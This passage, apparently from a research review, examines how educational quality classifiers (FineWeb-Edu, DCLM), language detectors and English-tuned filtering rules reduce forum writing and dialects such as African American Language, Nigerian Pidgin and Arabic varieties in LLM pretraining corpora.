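Dolma's experiments could provide a more direct test. The developers trained otherwise identical models on text filtered at the two toxicity cutoffs, and their test texts include equal numbers of AAL and White-aligned tweets. Comparing the two models' perplexity on those tweets would show whether the stricter filter makes a model worse at AAL in particular.

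## Classifiers that select educational and instructional pages

Most of the harm filters in the previous part remove less than a tenth of the text, while two newer quality classifiers each remove around nine tenths. The classifier used to build the FineWeb-Edu corpus selects pages that would be useful in a classroom, and the one used to build DCLM-Baseline selects text that resembles answers to questions. Developers have reused both corpora and copied both classifiers, so these selection criteria now affect the training text of many models.

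### FineWeb-Edu's scale from 0 to 5

*The FineWeb Datasets* explains how developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built the educational classifier. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, rate 460,000 FineWeb pages. The prompt awards up to five points, and each point is harder to earn than the last:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertisements.
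2. It covers matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. It introduces key concepts from school curricula and is coherent.
4. It would be highly useful for teaching up to grade-school level and has a clear, consistent style.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level and easy to follow.

The developers chose this level because they did not want the model to favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

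They then trained a small model to predict the ratings and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. They used 410,000 of the ratings for training and the rest for testing. They rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more, so a raw score just above 2.5 is enough.

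A forum thread in which a nurse explains how insulin works might earn three points. A thread in which people with diabetes compare their weeks would probably earn one or two, even if readers found it useful. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that the embedding model handles only 512 tokens at a time, so a long thread may get its score from its opening posts.

### DCLM's instructions and explanations

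In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up DCLM, a test bed for comparing ways to select training text. Participants use a fixed recipe to train models on text from the same pool of Common Crawl pages, so differences in the results should come from the data. After running 416 experiments, Li and colleagues chose a fastText classifier, a small model that scores a page by its words and two-word phrases.

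They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half ordinary ones. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and replies, and "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) adds that each forum example combines a question with its highest-voted answers.

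The ordinary examples were random pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules, so the classifier learned to distinguish explanations from fairly clean web text, including blogs and conversations, and not just from junk. Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages.

### Benchmark gains over rules alone

FineWeb had already been filtered with a full set of rules, so comparing it with FineWeb-Edu shows what the classifier added. The developers trained two otherwise identical models, each on 350 billion tokens from one of the corpora. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 33 percent with FineWeb to 37 percent with FineWeb-Edu, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46 to 57 percent.

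Wettig and colleagues tested the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same rule-filtered text. A model trained on a random sample averaged 51.6 percent over nine tasks, compared with 54.2 percent using FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 55.1 percent using DCLM's. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0 percent.

A classifier does not always improve on rules. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on text selected in different ways and averaged each model's scores over 22 tasks. On their scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

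| How the text was selected | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules, then classifier trained on OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 |
| Rules, then classifier trained on a mix like GPT-3's | 37.5 |
| RefinedWeb's rules alone | 36.9 |
| Rules, then classifier trained on Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Rules, then classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The rules-only figure comes from the published RefinedWeb corpus, whereas the classifiers ran on a reproduction of it, so small differences in the table may mean little. But the new reference corpus clearly did better than the older ones. Stricter selection also raised the score, from 38.7 when keeping the top 20 percent of pages to 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 41.0 for the top 10 percent. Developers who follow such results will choose a cutoff that removes most writing of every kind.

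*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared DCLM's unfiltered pool with versions at several stages of filtering. A model with a billion parameters reached its lowest loss, a measure of prediction error, on the unfiltered pool. Low loss does not guarantee high benchmark scores, but the result suggests that strict filtering may not always be best and that junk text harms models less than developers tend to assume.

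### Rules and classifiers in current pipelines

Most pipelines apply rules first and then a classifier. *FLUX* describes their designs as largely alike and argues that rules alone cannot remove text that is well formed but has little content. Many developers use corpora that have already been through both steps. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, among other sources, whose developers relied on the filtering already done for those corpora. However, they kept only the FineWeb-Edu pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of them. They probably applied this cutoff to the unrounded scores, since every page in FineWeb-Edu already has a rounded score of 3 or more.

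Some developers add further classifiers. *IMU-1* (2026) reports running FineWeb-Edu's classifier over DCLM text, with a cutoff of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) starts from a version of FineWeb-Edu and keeps only pages above the median for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. Only 16 percent of the pages pass all three tests.

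Researchers have also adapted these designs to languages other than English. According to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), one project trained DCLM-style classifiers for 20 languages, and another used machine translation and the scores of English classifiers to train a single classifier for 17 languages. The second approach could carry the English classifiers' preferences into the other languages.

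Other developers relaxed the rules to get more text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, argue that removing 90 percent of the data leaves too little for long training runs. They combined several classifiers, relied less on rules and had a language model rephrase some of the text. Their full corpus matched DCLM on MMLU and contained four times as many unique tokens of real text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) summarises their finding that dropping the rules for pages classifiers had already selected yielded more text without making the models worse. Nvidia still used the recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and trained that model only on pages of medium quality or better.

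The same idea made little difference in European Portuguese. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) used a classifier to exempt highly rated pages from its rules, but this kept only 0.4 percent more documents, so it returned to rules alone at that step. How much good text the rules discard evidently depends on the rules, the classifier and the crawl.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes compound filters for pages of computer code, which the developers applied after sorting pages by subject. A rule could remove a page of code only if its quality score was also low. A similar safeguard for forums would protect only the community writing that classifiers already rate well. It would save a thread of short lines with a high score, but rules could still remove a casual thread with a low one.

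### How style changes an educational score

The Wikipedia-style rewrites by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, described in the part on GPT-3's classifier, reversed FineWeb-Edu's decision for about 7 percent of pages, according to the study's summary. The detailed results give 6 percent. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of the text. At a stricter cutoff of 4, about 1 percent of pages passed only after rewriting.

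Some of this effect may be intended, because the prompt rewards coherence and a clear style. Putting a muddled page in order arguably makes it better for teaching. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewriting model may also have introduced errors or changed the content.

The researchers also checked the large model's ratings, which the small classifier learns to imitate. They chose 100 pages from those whose scores had changed most, and three people rated each page using the same prompt. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers conclude that many of the classifier's faults come from the large model's ratings. The gap may be smaller on typical pages, because they chose pages on which the classifier was sensitive to style.

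Ratings could disadvantage dialect in the same way. If the large model wrongly rates African American Language (AAL) grammar as incoherent, it may not give the third point, and the small classifier will learn to score the same way. The study did not rewrite any pages in a dialect, so it does not show whether this happens. A test could apply the AAL grammar rules from *Multi-VALUE* to pages that score just above the cutoff. Paired tweets would be a poor test because few tweets would score three points in any variety.

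### Forums, blogs and other page types

The figures from Wettig and colleagues for blogs and forums, given in the part on *AboutMe*, come from a study that sorted pages into 24 formats. A small model assigned the formats by imitating a large model's labels. The table shows how each classifier changed the shares of ten formats.

The last two columns are calculated from their figures with the share formula. Each classifier kept about 15 percent of all text, so the percentage of a format that it kept is 15 times the format's new share divided by its old share.

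| Page type | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu | Share after DCLM | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 23% | 49% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 10% | 43% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 10% | 31% |
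| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 7% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5% | 4% |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept encyclopedia-style articles at about eight times the rate for comment sections and forums. DCLM's classifier raised the share of every kind of community writing in the table except user reviews, but it still removed 78 percent of the text from comment sections and forums and 83 percent of the text from blogs.

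The format labels are imperfect, but the errors are too small to explain the biggest differences in the table. When the large model was confident of a label, the small model agreed with it 92 percent of the time, but only about 81 percent of the time for the hardest format. The researchers merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart.

A classifier can raise the share of community writing and still leave little dialect in the data. DCLM's classifier nearly tripled the share of creative writing, a category that includes song lyrics, and raised the share of forums by half. Yet only 0.01 percent of pages in DCLM-Baseline have the AAL label. Earlier filters may have removed most of the AAL, or the forum posts and lyrics that the classifier kept may contain little of it.

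### Explanation and ordinary conversation

A classifier trained partly on the best-voted answers in the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" may not favour all forum writing. Those answers respond to a stranger's question, give reasons and assume little knowledge. Members of a long-running forum for adoptive parents may refer to one another's children by name and leave a great deal unsaid.

Including chatty posts in the reference corpus may do little to raise the scores of similar posts on the web, because an ideal classifier scores a kind of text by how common it is in the reference corpus compared with the ordinary web.

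| Kind of text | Share of reference corpus | Share of ordinary web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 60% | 5% | 60 / (60 + 5) = 0.92 |
| Casual conversation | 10% | 20% | 10 / (10 + 20) = 0.33 |

A tenth of the reference corpus is conversation, but conversation still scores badly because it is even more common on the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues observed this effect in trained models. They divided KnowledgePile, a reference corpus, into tenths by score, then trained models on increasingly strict selections of web text. With stricter selection, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth but much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the classifier discards the part of its reference corpus that most resembles the ordinary web.

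They conclude that the method works mainly by removing text typical of the web, not by finding text like the reference corpus. Removing this text improved accuracy on school science questions because much of it was noise. But ordinary conversation is also typical of the web, and the score does not measure noise separately.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed clean and corrupted documents. Training on cleaner text helped models even on corrupted test text. The classifiers' selections did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the scores reflect style and subject more than cleanliness.

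Wettig and colleagues provide indirect evidence that DCLM's classifier favors explanation. The classifier more than tripled the share of question-and-answer forums but raised the share of comment sections and discussion forums by only half. The share of pages about social life (family, friends, relationships and community) fell from 4.8 to 4.4 percent, even though the share of forums as a whole rose.

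They also replaced each classifier's selection with random pages in the same mix of topics and formats. The random pages preserved 84 percent of the average benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only 35 percent of the gain from DCLM's. Much of the effect of DCLM's classifier therefore comes from which pages it picks within each topic and format.

The classifier keeps 22 percent of forum text overall, but this figure could hide a strong preference for explanatory threads. If a third of forum text were explanatory and the classifier kept 55 percent of it, the classifier would be keeping only about 6 percent of the rest. Wettig and colleagues did not separate explanatory threads from conversational ones, so the actual figures are unknown.

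### Predicting tweets after educational filtering

The comparison proposed in the previous part tests how well two models predict AAL and White-aligned tweets when only the filtering of their training text differs. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports such a comparison for the educational classifier. The developers measured the perplexity of their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models on many kinds of text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction.

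| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-aligned tweets | 247 | 575 | × 2.3 |
| White-aligned tweets | 99 | 192 | × 2.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | × 1.3 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 12.2 | × 1.0 |
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | × 0.8 |

Perplexity rose more on AAL-aligned tweets than on any other text in the detailed results. Apart from tweets, it rose by no more than about 40 percent on any source. The two models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so the change in data is the likely cause. This rise in perplexity is much stronger evidence of harm than a count of missing pages.

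Most of the increase was not specific to AAL, however, because perplexity on White-aligned tweets also nearly doubled. FineWeb-Edu contains little casual writing of any kind. The gap between the two varieties still widened. Perplexity on AAL-aligned tweets was 2.5 times as high as on White-aligned tweets with FineWeb and 3.0 times as high with FineWeb-Edu. Differences in topic or spelling between the two sets of tweets could account for some of this.

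The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of rule-based filters, because both models trained on text that had passed FineWeb's rules. AAL-aligned tweets were already much harder to predict even without the educational filter. To measure how much the rules contributed, the developers would have needed a third model trained on text that had not passed them.

### Combining classifiers

Using several classifiers can protect more kinds of writing than using one, but only if a page needs to pass just one of them. At the cutoffs that Wettig and colleagues used, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 8 percent of the text from comment sections and forums, and DCLM's kept 22 percent. A pipeline that accepted pages that passed either classifier would keep between 22 and 30 percent, depending on how much the two selections overlapped. A pipeline that required pages to pass both, as IMU-1's does with its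 own cutoffs, would keep at most 8 percent.

Emami Gohari and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with their own educational classifier, their readability formula, and a check for pages that split into an unusual number of tokens. The limits for readability and token counts vary by subject. The combination kept about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and raised the average on 11 benchmarks by 2.73 percentage points, so it is possible to improve on rules without strict filtering. They chose the combination for its benchmark results and the amount of text it kept, so it may still treat dialects unequally.

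### Quotas by page type

A developer can also set each page type's share of the corpus in advance, then use the classifier only to choose pages within each type. Forum threads then have to outscore other forum threads instead of encyclopedia articles. *Olmo 3* applies a similar idea to topics and contrasts it with DCLM's single cutoff for all pages.

Wettig and colleagues tested quotas for combinations of topic and format. To set the quotas, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag. Adding the quotas raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2 percent for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1 to 56.1 percent for DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had done worse than random selection on HellaSwag, but with the quotas its score on that benchmark rose from 56.0 to 62.5 percent.

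But benchmark-based quotas can also reduce community writing. The predicted mixture set comment sections and forums at 6.2 percent, which is more than FineWeb-Edu's classifier left but only half of what DCLM's left. It set user reviews at nearly zero. A developer who wanted to preserve forum writing could instead keep its original share of 8.3 percent. The classifier would still select which threads to keep within that quota, so it could drop AAL posts in favor of standard English ones.

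### Removing lines and rewriting pages

In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) removed poor lines instead of whole pages. Their definition of good text explicitly includes forum posts, blogs and interviews. They had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents, and 86 percent of the lines were clean according to the final labels. The rest were mostly formatting debris, references and advertising. They then trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to filter a larger sample.

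Models trained on the filtered text did better on HellaSwag, even with up to 25 percent less data. The method would remove an advertisement from the middle of a thread and keep the conversation. It would need testing on dialect, because one of its categories is offensive or inappropriate content. The classifier distinguished this category least reliably, and annotators have often misread AAL as offensive.

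Rewriting pages is a riskier remedy for the loss of dialect. *From Data to Device* trained a German version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, used it to find pages that scored slightly too low, and had a language model rephrase them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports 2.1 trillion new tokens made by rephrasing pages of medium-high quality. Rephrasing saves information that a filter might discard, but if the model turns AAL into standard English, the corpus loses the writer's dialect.

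### Scores as labels

Developers can also store a page's scores alongside its text and decide later whether to remove the page. Beam's developers attached both rule results and classifier scores to their pages so that later steps could select pages flexibly. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) publishes such labels for 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents. It applies filters only at training time, which leaves about 48 percent of the pairs. These pairs train search models, but the same method would work for pretraining text.

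Labeling pages instead of deleting them lets developers reverse their choice of what to train on, and it would let outsiders run rules and classifiers on the same pages at any cutoff. Labels alone do not add community writing to a model's training data, since developers may still train only on the highest-scoring pages. The main drawback is storage, because developers have to keep the nine tenths of the text they would otherwise delete.

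## Language detectors and English-tuned rules on other dialects

A language detector usually has to identify a page as English before a quality classifier scores it for an English corpus. The detector can reject pages written in a dialect or in a creole, a language that grew out of contact between several others and often takes most of its words from one of them. Teams that build Arabic or German corpora have the same problem with dialects of those languages, and they also inherit rules with thresholds chosen for standard English.

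### How a detector scores a page

A detector for a whole crawl has to be fast. Most are simple models that look at short runs of characters, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2*, which describes a corpus of over 1,000 languages. In training, the model learns how strongly each run points to each language. It combines this evidence into one total per language, then turns the totals into shares that add up to 1:

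score for English = e^(total for English) / sum of e^(total) over all languages

Suppose a page in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, has totals of 3.0 for English, 2.7 for Nigerian Pidgin, 1.0 for Danish, and negligible amounts for other languages. Its English score is e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^2.7 + e^1.0) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 14.9 + 2.7) = 0.53. English scores highest, but FineWeb still removes the page because 0.53 is below its cutoff of 0.65. Switching between English and Yoruba can lower a page's English score in the same way, and mixed-language pages were one reason detectors removed more Asian sites in *AboutMe*.

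Detectors can also assign high confidence to the wrong language. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) gives the example of the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which the detector langid.py labelled Danish with more than 99.9 percent confidence. "Af" and "den" are common Danish words.

### Tweets in African American Language

Blodgett and O'Connor tested four detectors on 20,000 tweets from 2013, half of them AAL-aligned and half White-aligned. They compared tweets of similar length, because short texts are harder to identify. They also read hundreds of the tweets, and nearly all were in English. The table shows how often each detector chose another language.

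| Detector | AAL-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AAL-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 32.0% | 29.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| IBM Watson | 37.2% | 22.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 12.4% | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Twitter | 46.0% | 26.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

Three of the detectors had low error rates but high removal ratios on longer AAL-aligned tweets. The ratio for langid.py rose from 1.1 to 19, though the 19 depends on only about five misidentified White-aligned tweets. Twitter's detector made more mistakes on long White-aligned tweets than on long AAL-aligned ones.

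Most web pages are longer than tweets, so a detector would probably misidentify few pages written in AAL. But the test counted a tweet as English whenever English had the highest score, and requiring an English score of at least 0.65 or 0.99 would reject more tweets. The errors on short tweets also suggest that scoring each paragraph separately to handle bilingual pages could delete short AAL replies from a forum.

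These results are mainly of historical interest because the researchers ran three of the detectors in 2017 and used Twitter's labels from 2013. *Data Caricatures* reports only average scores for its language detector, and no one appears to have published the share of genuine AAL pages that a current detector removes at a cutoff developers use.

### Close languages in newer tests

Newer detectors cover many more languages but still confuse closely related ones. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) worked on three difficult groups: Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian; the Romance varieties of northern Italy and southern France; and the Scandinavian languages. They added training data and a label for noise, and merged some variants that detectors had trouble separating. Merging avoids the confusion, but the detector can no longer identify those variants individually. Combining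 several detectors made the labels more precise but substantially reduced the amount of text found in languages with few online resources.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language detectors on lines of web text that volunteers had labelled, covering 109 languages. It concludes that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. Those tests tend to use clean writing, such as professional translations, and for many small languages the detectors have learned mostly from religious texts. Even the new test may be too easy, because the pages volunteers saw were selected using existing detectors, so a dialect page that no detector recognised was unlikely to be included.

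Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also used langid.py to remove stray English lines from the other languages, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin because the detector misclassified too much of it as English. The same error would let Pidgin pages into an English corpus and remove them from a Pidgin one.

People don't always agree on the right label either. Volunteers gave conflicting labels to 2,137 lines, more than half of them in Arabic. In 283 cases, one label was Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and the other was Egyptian Arabic. A detector that must choose one label cannot show that both may be reasonable.

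### English rules on a Nigerian Pidgin thread

An invented forum post shows what two of the Gopher rules can do to Nigerian Pidgin:

> Abeg, who sabi where dem dey sell fuel for Surulere today? I don waka reach three filling station, but everywhere don close. Light no dey since yesterday, and my pikin no fit sleep.

In standard English, this would be: "Please, who knows where they are selling fuel in Surulere today? I've walked to three filling stations, but everywhere is closed. There has been no power since yesterday, and my child can't sleep." Both versions have 33 words, so both fail the 50-word minimum.

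Suppose someone then replies, "My brother, go Ojuelegba. Dem dey sell am there, but queue long well well. Carry water follow body because sun hot." In standard English, that is, "Brother, go to Ojuelegba. They're selling it there, but the queue is very long. Take water with you because the sun is hot." The thread now has 54 words in Pidgin or 56 in English, so both versions pass the length rule.

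The common-word rule requires at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". The English thread has four of them, but the Pidgin thread has only "and", so the rule removes the Pidgin thread. Pidgin writers often use "di" for "the", "dat" for "that" and "get" for "have". They also use "be" and "and", so a long Pidgin article would probably pass, while short, casual threads are most at risk of removal.

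### A good Arabic article that failed

Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), who developed the Fanar Arabic language models in Qatar, found a similar problem with a length rule. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* shows a high-quality Arabic article that fails a filter the paper attributes to C4. The filter requires three paragraphs of at least 200 characters each, and the article has only one. This rule is not among those published for English C4 and probably comes from mC4, Google's multilingual version.

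A minimum character count may be stricter for Arabic than for English because the same content can take fewer characters in Arabic. Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels and attach the definite article and pronouns to other words.

Abbas and colleagues therefore set new thresholds by hand. They adapted 20 common measures to Arabic punctuation, digits and diacritics, then sorted pages into ten bands by score on each measure. They read about 100 random pages from each band before choosing a cutoff. For example, many pages with fewer than one unique word in five were advertisements.

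They then added a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia text in Modern Standard Arabic, which removed the 5 percent of text that was hardest to predict. Arabic speakers widely use regional dialects on social media, and these differ from the standard in grammar and vocabulary, so such a filter would probably remove a disproportionate share of dialect posts. The training data did include dialect writing, but the description of the filters gives no figure for how much of it they removed.

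### Separate thresholds for each language

*FineWeb2* sets thresholds automatically. For language detection, Penedo and colleagues use the formula

cutoff = median score − one standard deviation

with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. They chose it after training small models on text filtered at different cutoffs in nine languages. The cutoff is 0.88 for Arabic and 0.3 for Swahili. By contrast, mC4 used 0.7 for every language, and CC-100, another multilingual corpus, used 0.5.

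Even a cutoff as low as 0.3 removed 64 percent of the pages labelled Swahili. Benchmark scores improved, so many of the removed pages were probably not useful Swahili text.

A high cutoff can remove writing that mixes dialects. If a page scores 0.55 for Standard Arabic and 0.40 for Egyptian, the detector labels it Standard, and the 0.88 cutoff then removes it rather than moving it to the Egyptian collection. The Arabic cutoff removed about 5 percent of pages, but *FineWeb2* does not report how many contained dialect.

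AAL pages can similarly be left out of both FineWeb and FineWeb2. FineWeb2 starts with the roughly 60 percent of crawled pages that FineWeb's English filter rejected, and it contains no English collection. An AAL page with an English score of 0.6 is therefore missing from FineWeb, and it can enter FineWeb2 only if the second detector misclassifies it as another language.

Penedo and colleagues also tested whether FineWeb's English rule thresholds work in other languages. For two of the three groups of rules, they did not train models with the English thresholds, because either a single rule would have removed over 75 percent of the text in at least one language or the rules would have removed nothing. For the third group, which limits repetition, the English thresholds worked better than no filter but worse than thresholds adjusted to each language.

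Some of the adjusted values were based on Wikipedia text. For FineWeb's own rules, such as those on punctuation and short lines, the chosen method sets each threshold to remove 10 percent of the reference text. In tests, this method removed about 40 percent of the crawled text on average. Rules set this way depend on a reference corpus, much as a quality classifier does, and may remove forum text because it isn't laid out like an encyclopedia.

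Penedo and colleagues kept the 50-word minimum for every language but gave each its own list of common words. The Pidgin thread would probably pass with a Pidgin list, since "dey" and "no" are frequent words, but the original 33-word post would still fail the length minimum.

These lists also depend on clean reference text. The first list for Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, contained English words because Dagbani Wikipedia included untranslated English articles. Filtering with that list kept most of 2 terabytes of supposedly Dagbani text, which was largely English and German. A corrected list removed over 99 percent of it.

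### Dialects in the shadow of a larger language

Penedo and colleagues added another rule for smaller languages whose collections seemed to contain a lot of text in other languages. A page must include at least one word that is distinctive of its language, as measured by

affinity = uses of the word in that language / uses in all languages

The list includes only words with an affinity above 0.85. If "pikin" appeared 600 times in Nigerian Pidgin and 400 times in other creoles, its affinity would be 0.6, so it would be left out. Words shared with standard English would usually have even lower affinities.

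The resulting list for Nigerian Pidgin was short and removed genuine Pidgin pages, including one from the BBC's Pidgin service. The developers then restored pages whose web addresses contained terms such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This keeps the BBC page but may still remove a personal blog at an ordinary ".com" address.

Native speakers then checked 2,000 pages in each of three collections: Gilaki, spoken in northern Iran; Bavarian; and Moroccan Arabic.

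| Label | Correct before the word rule | Correct after the word rule | Genuine pages the rule removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 2.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 11.4% |

The last column directly measures how much dialect writing a rule removed. The figure for Moroccan Arabic is imprecise, because the percentages imply that the rule removed 4 of only 35 genuine pages. The true rate could plausibly be 5 to 26 percent. The audit also does not cover Moroccan pages that the detector had already labelled as Standard Arabic. These might still reach a model's training data, but nobody could count them as Moroccan.

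FineWeb2 lists about 2.4 million Moroccan Arabic pages, compared with 0.9 million Egyptian and 62 million Standard Arabic pages. If the labelling accuracy found in the audit holds for the finished collection, only about 98,000 of the pages labelled Moroccan are actually in Moroccan Arabic.

Swiss German similarly shares a script and much of its vocabulary with standard German. It is not among the 80 largest collections in FineWeb2, and no published removal rate was found for it, for either rule-based or model-based filters.

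Many of the smaller collections probably contain little community writing. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's 1,868 collections, more than half the pages come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. This is partly because little else is online in these languages, but the detector was also trained on religious text for many of them.

### Adding classifiers to multilingual corpora

Multilingual teams have mostly kept the rules and added classifiers after them. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages and kept the top-scoring 10 percent of FineWeb2 pages. In their experiments, models trained on the filtered text could match the exam-question scores of models trained on the unfiltered text with as little as 15 percent of the training tokens.

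Messmer and colleagues' examples of good text were mainly instructions with replies and exam questions. In one of the collections they used, the German questions came mostly from driving tests. A neighbourhood forum in Swiss German would have little in common with these examples. They say fairness is beyond the scope of their work, and they released the data partly so that others could look for biases. The release includes one Arabic collection, with no separate ones for Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic.

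*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* compares rules and classifiers on Arabic text. Rules from C4, Gopher and FineWeb raised average benchmark accuracy only from 33.61 to 33.65 percent. Removing duplicates raised it to 34.03 percent, and an educational classifier then raised it to 34.70 percent. The developers accept that filtering loses some useful text but argue that it removes far more noise.

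They also tested quality classifiers with different reference corpora on 52 pages, half of which people had judged good. The reported scores imply that a classifier using only Wikipedia recognised 2 of the 26 good pages, while one that also used FineWeb2 recognised 25. The two classifiers also learned from different ordinary text, so the reference corpus may not explain the whole difference.

Classifier cutoffs may transfer between languages no better than rule thresholds do. *DAiSy* (2026) reports that a multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored only 1.56 percent of FineWeb2 pages in six large languages at 3 or more. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9 percent of English text, but it would keep only about 2 percent if it did not round scores, so rounding accounts for most of the apparent difference.

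None of these projects' descriptions of their classifiers includes a count of dialect pages before and after filtering, and no such count turned up elsewhere for a dialect of a language other than English. One could be made from FineWeb2, which Penedo and colleagues released both before and after applying its rules. Native speakers could label a sample from the earlier version, and researchers could then run the rules and a classifier on the same pages. For Moroccan Arabic, the speakers would have to read about 5,700 pages tagged as Moroccan Arabic to find 100 that really are.
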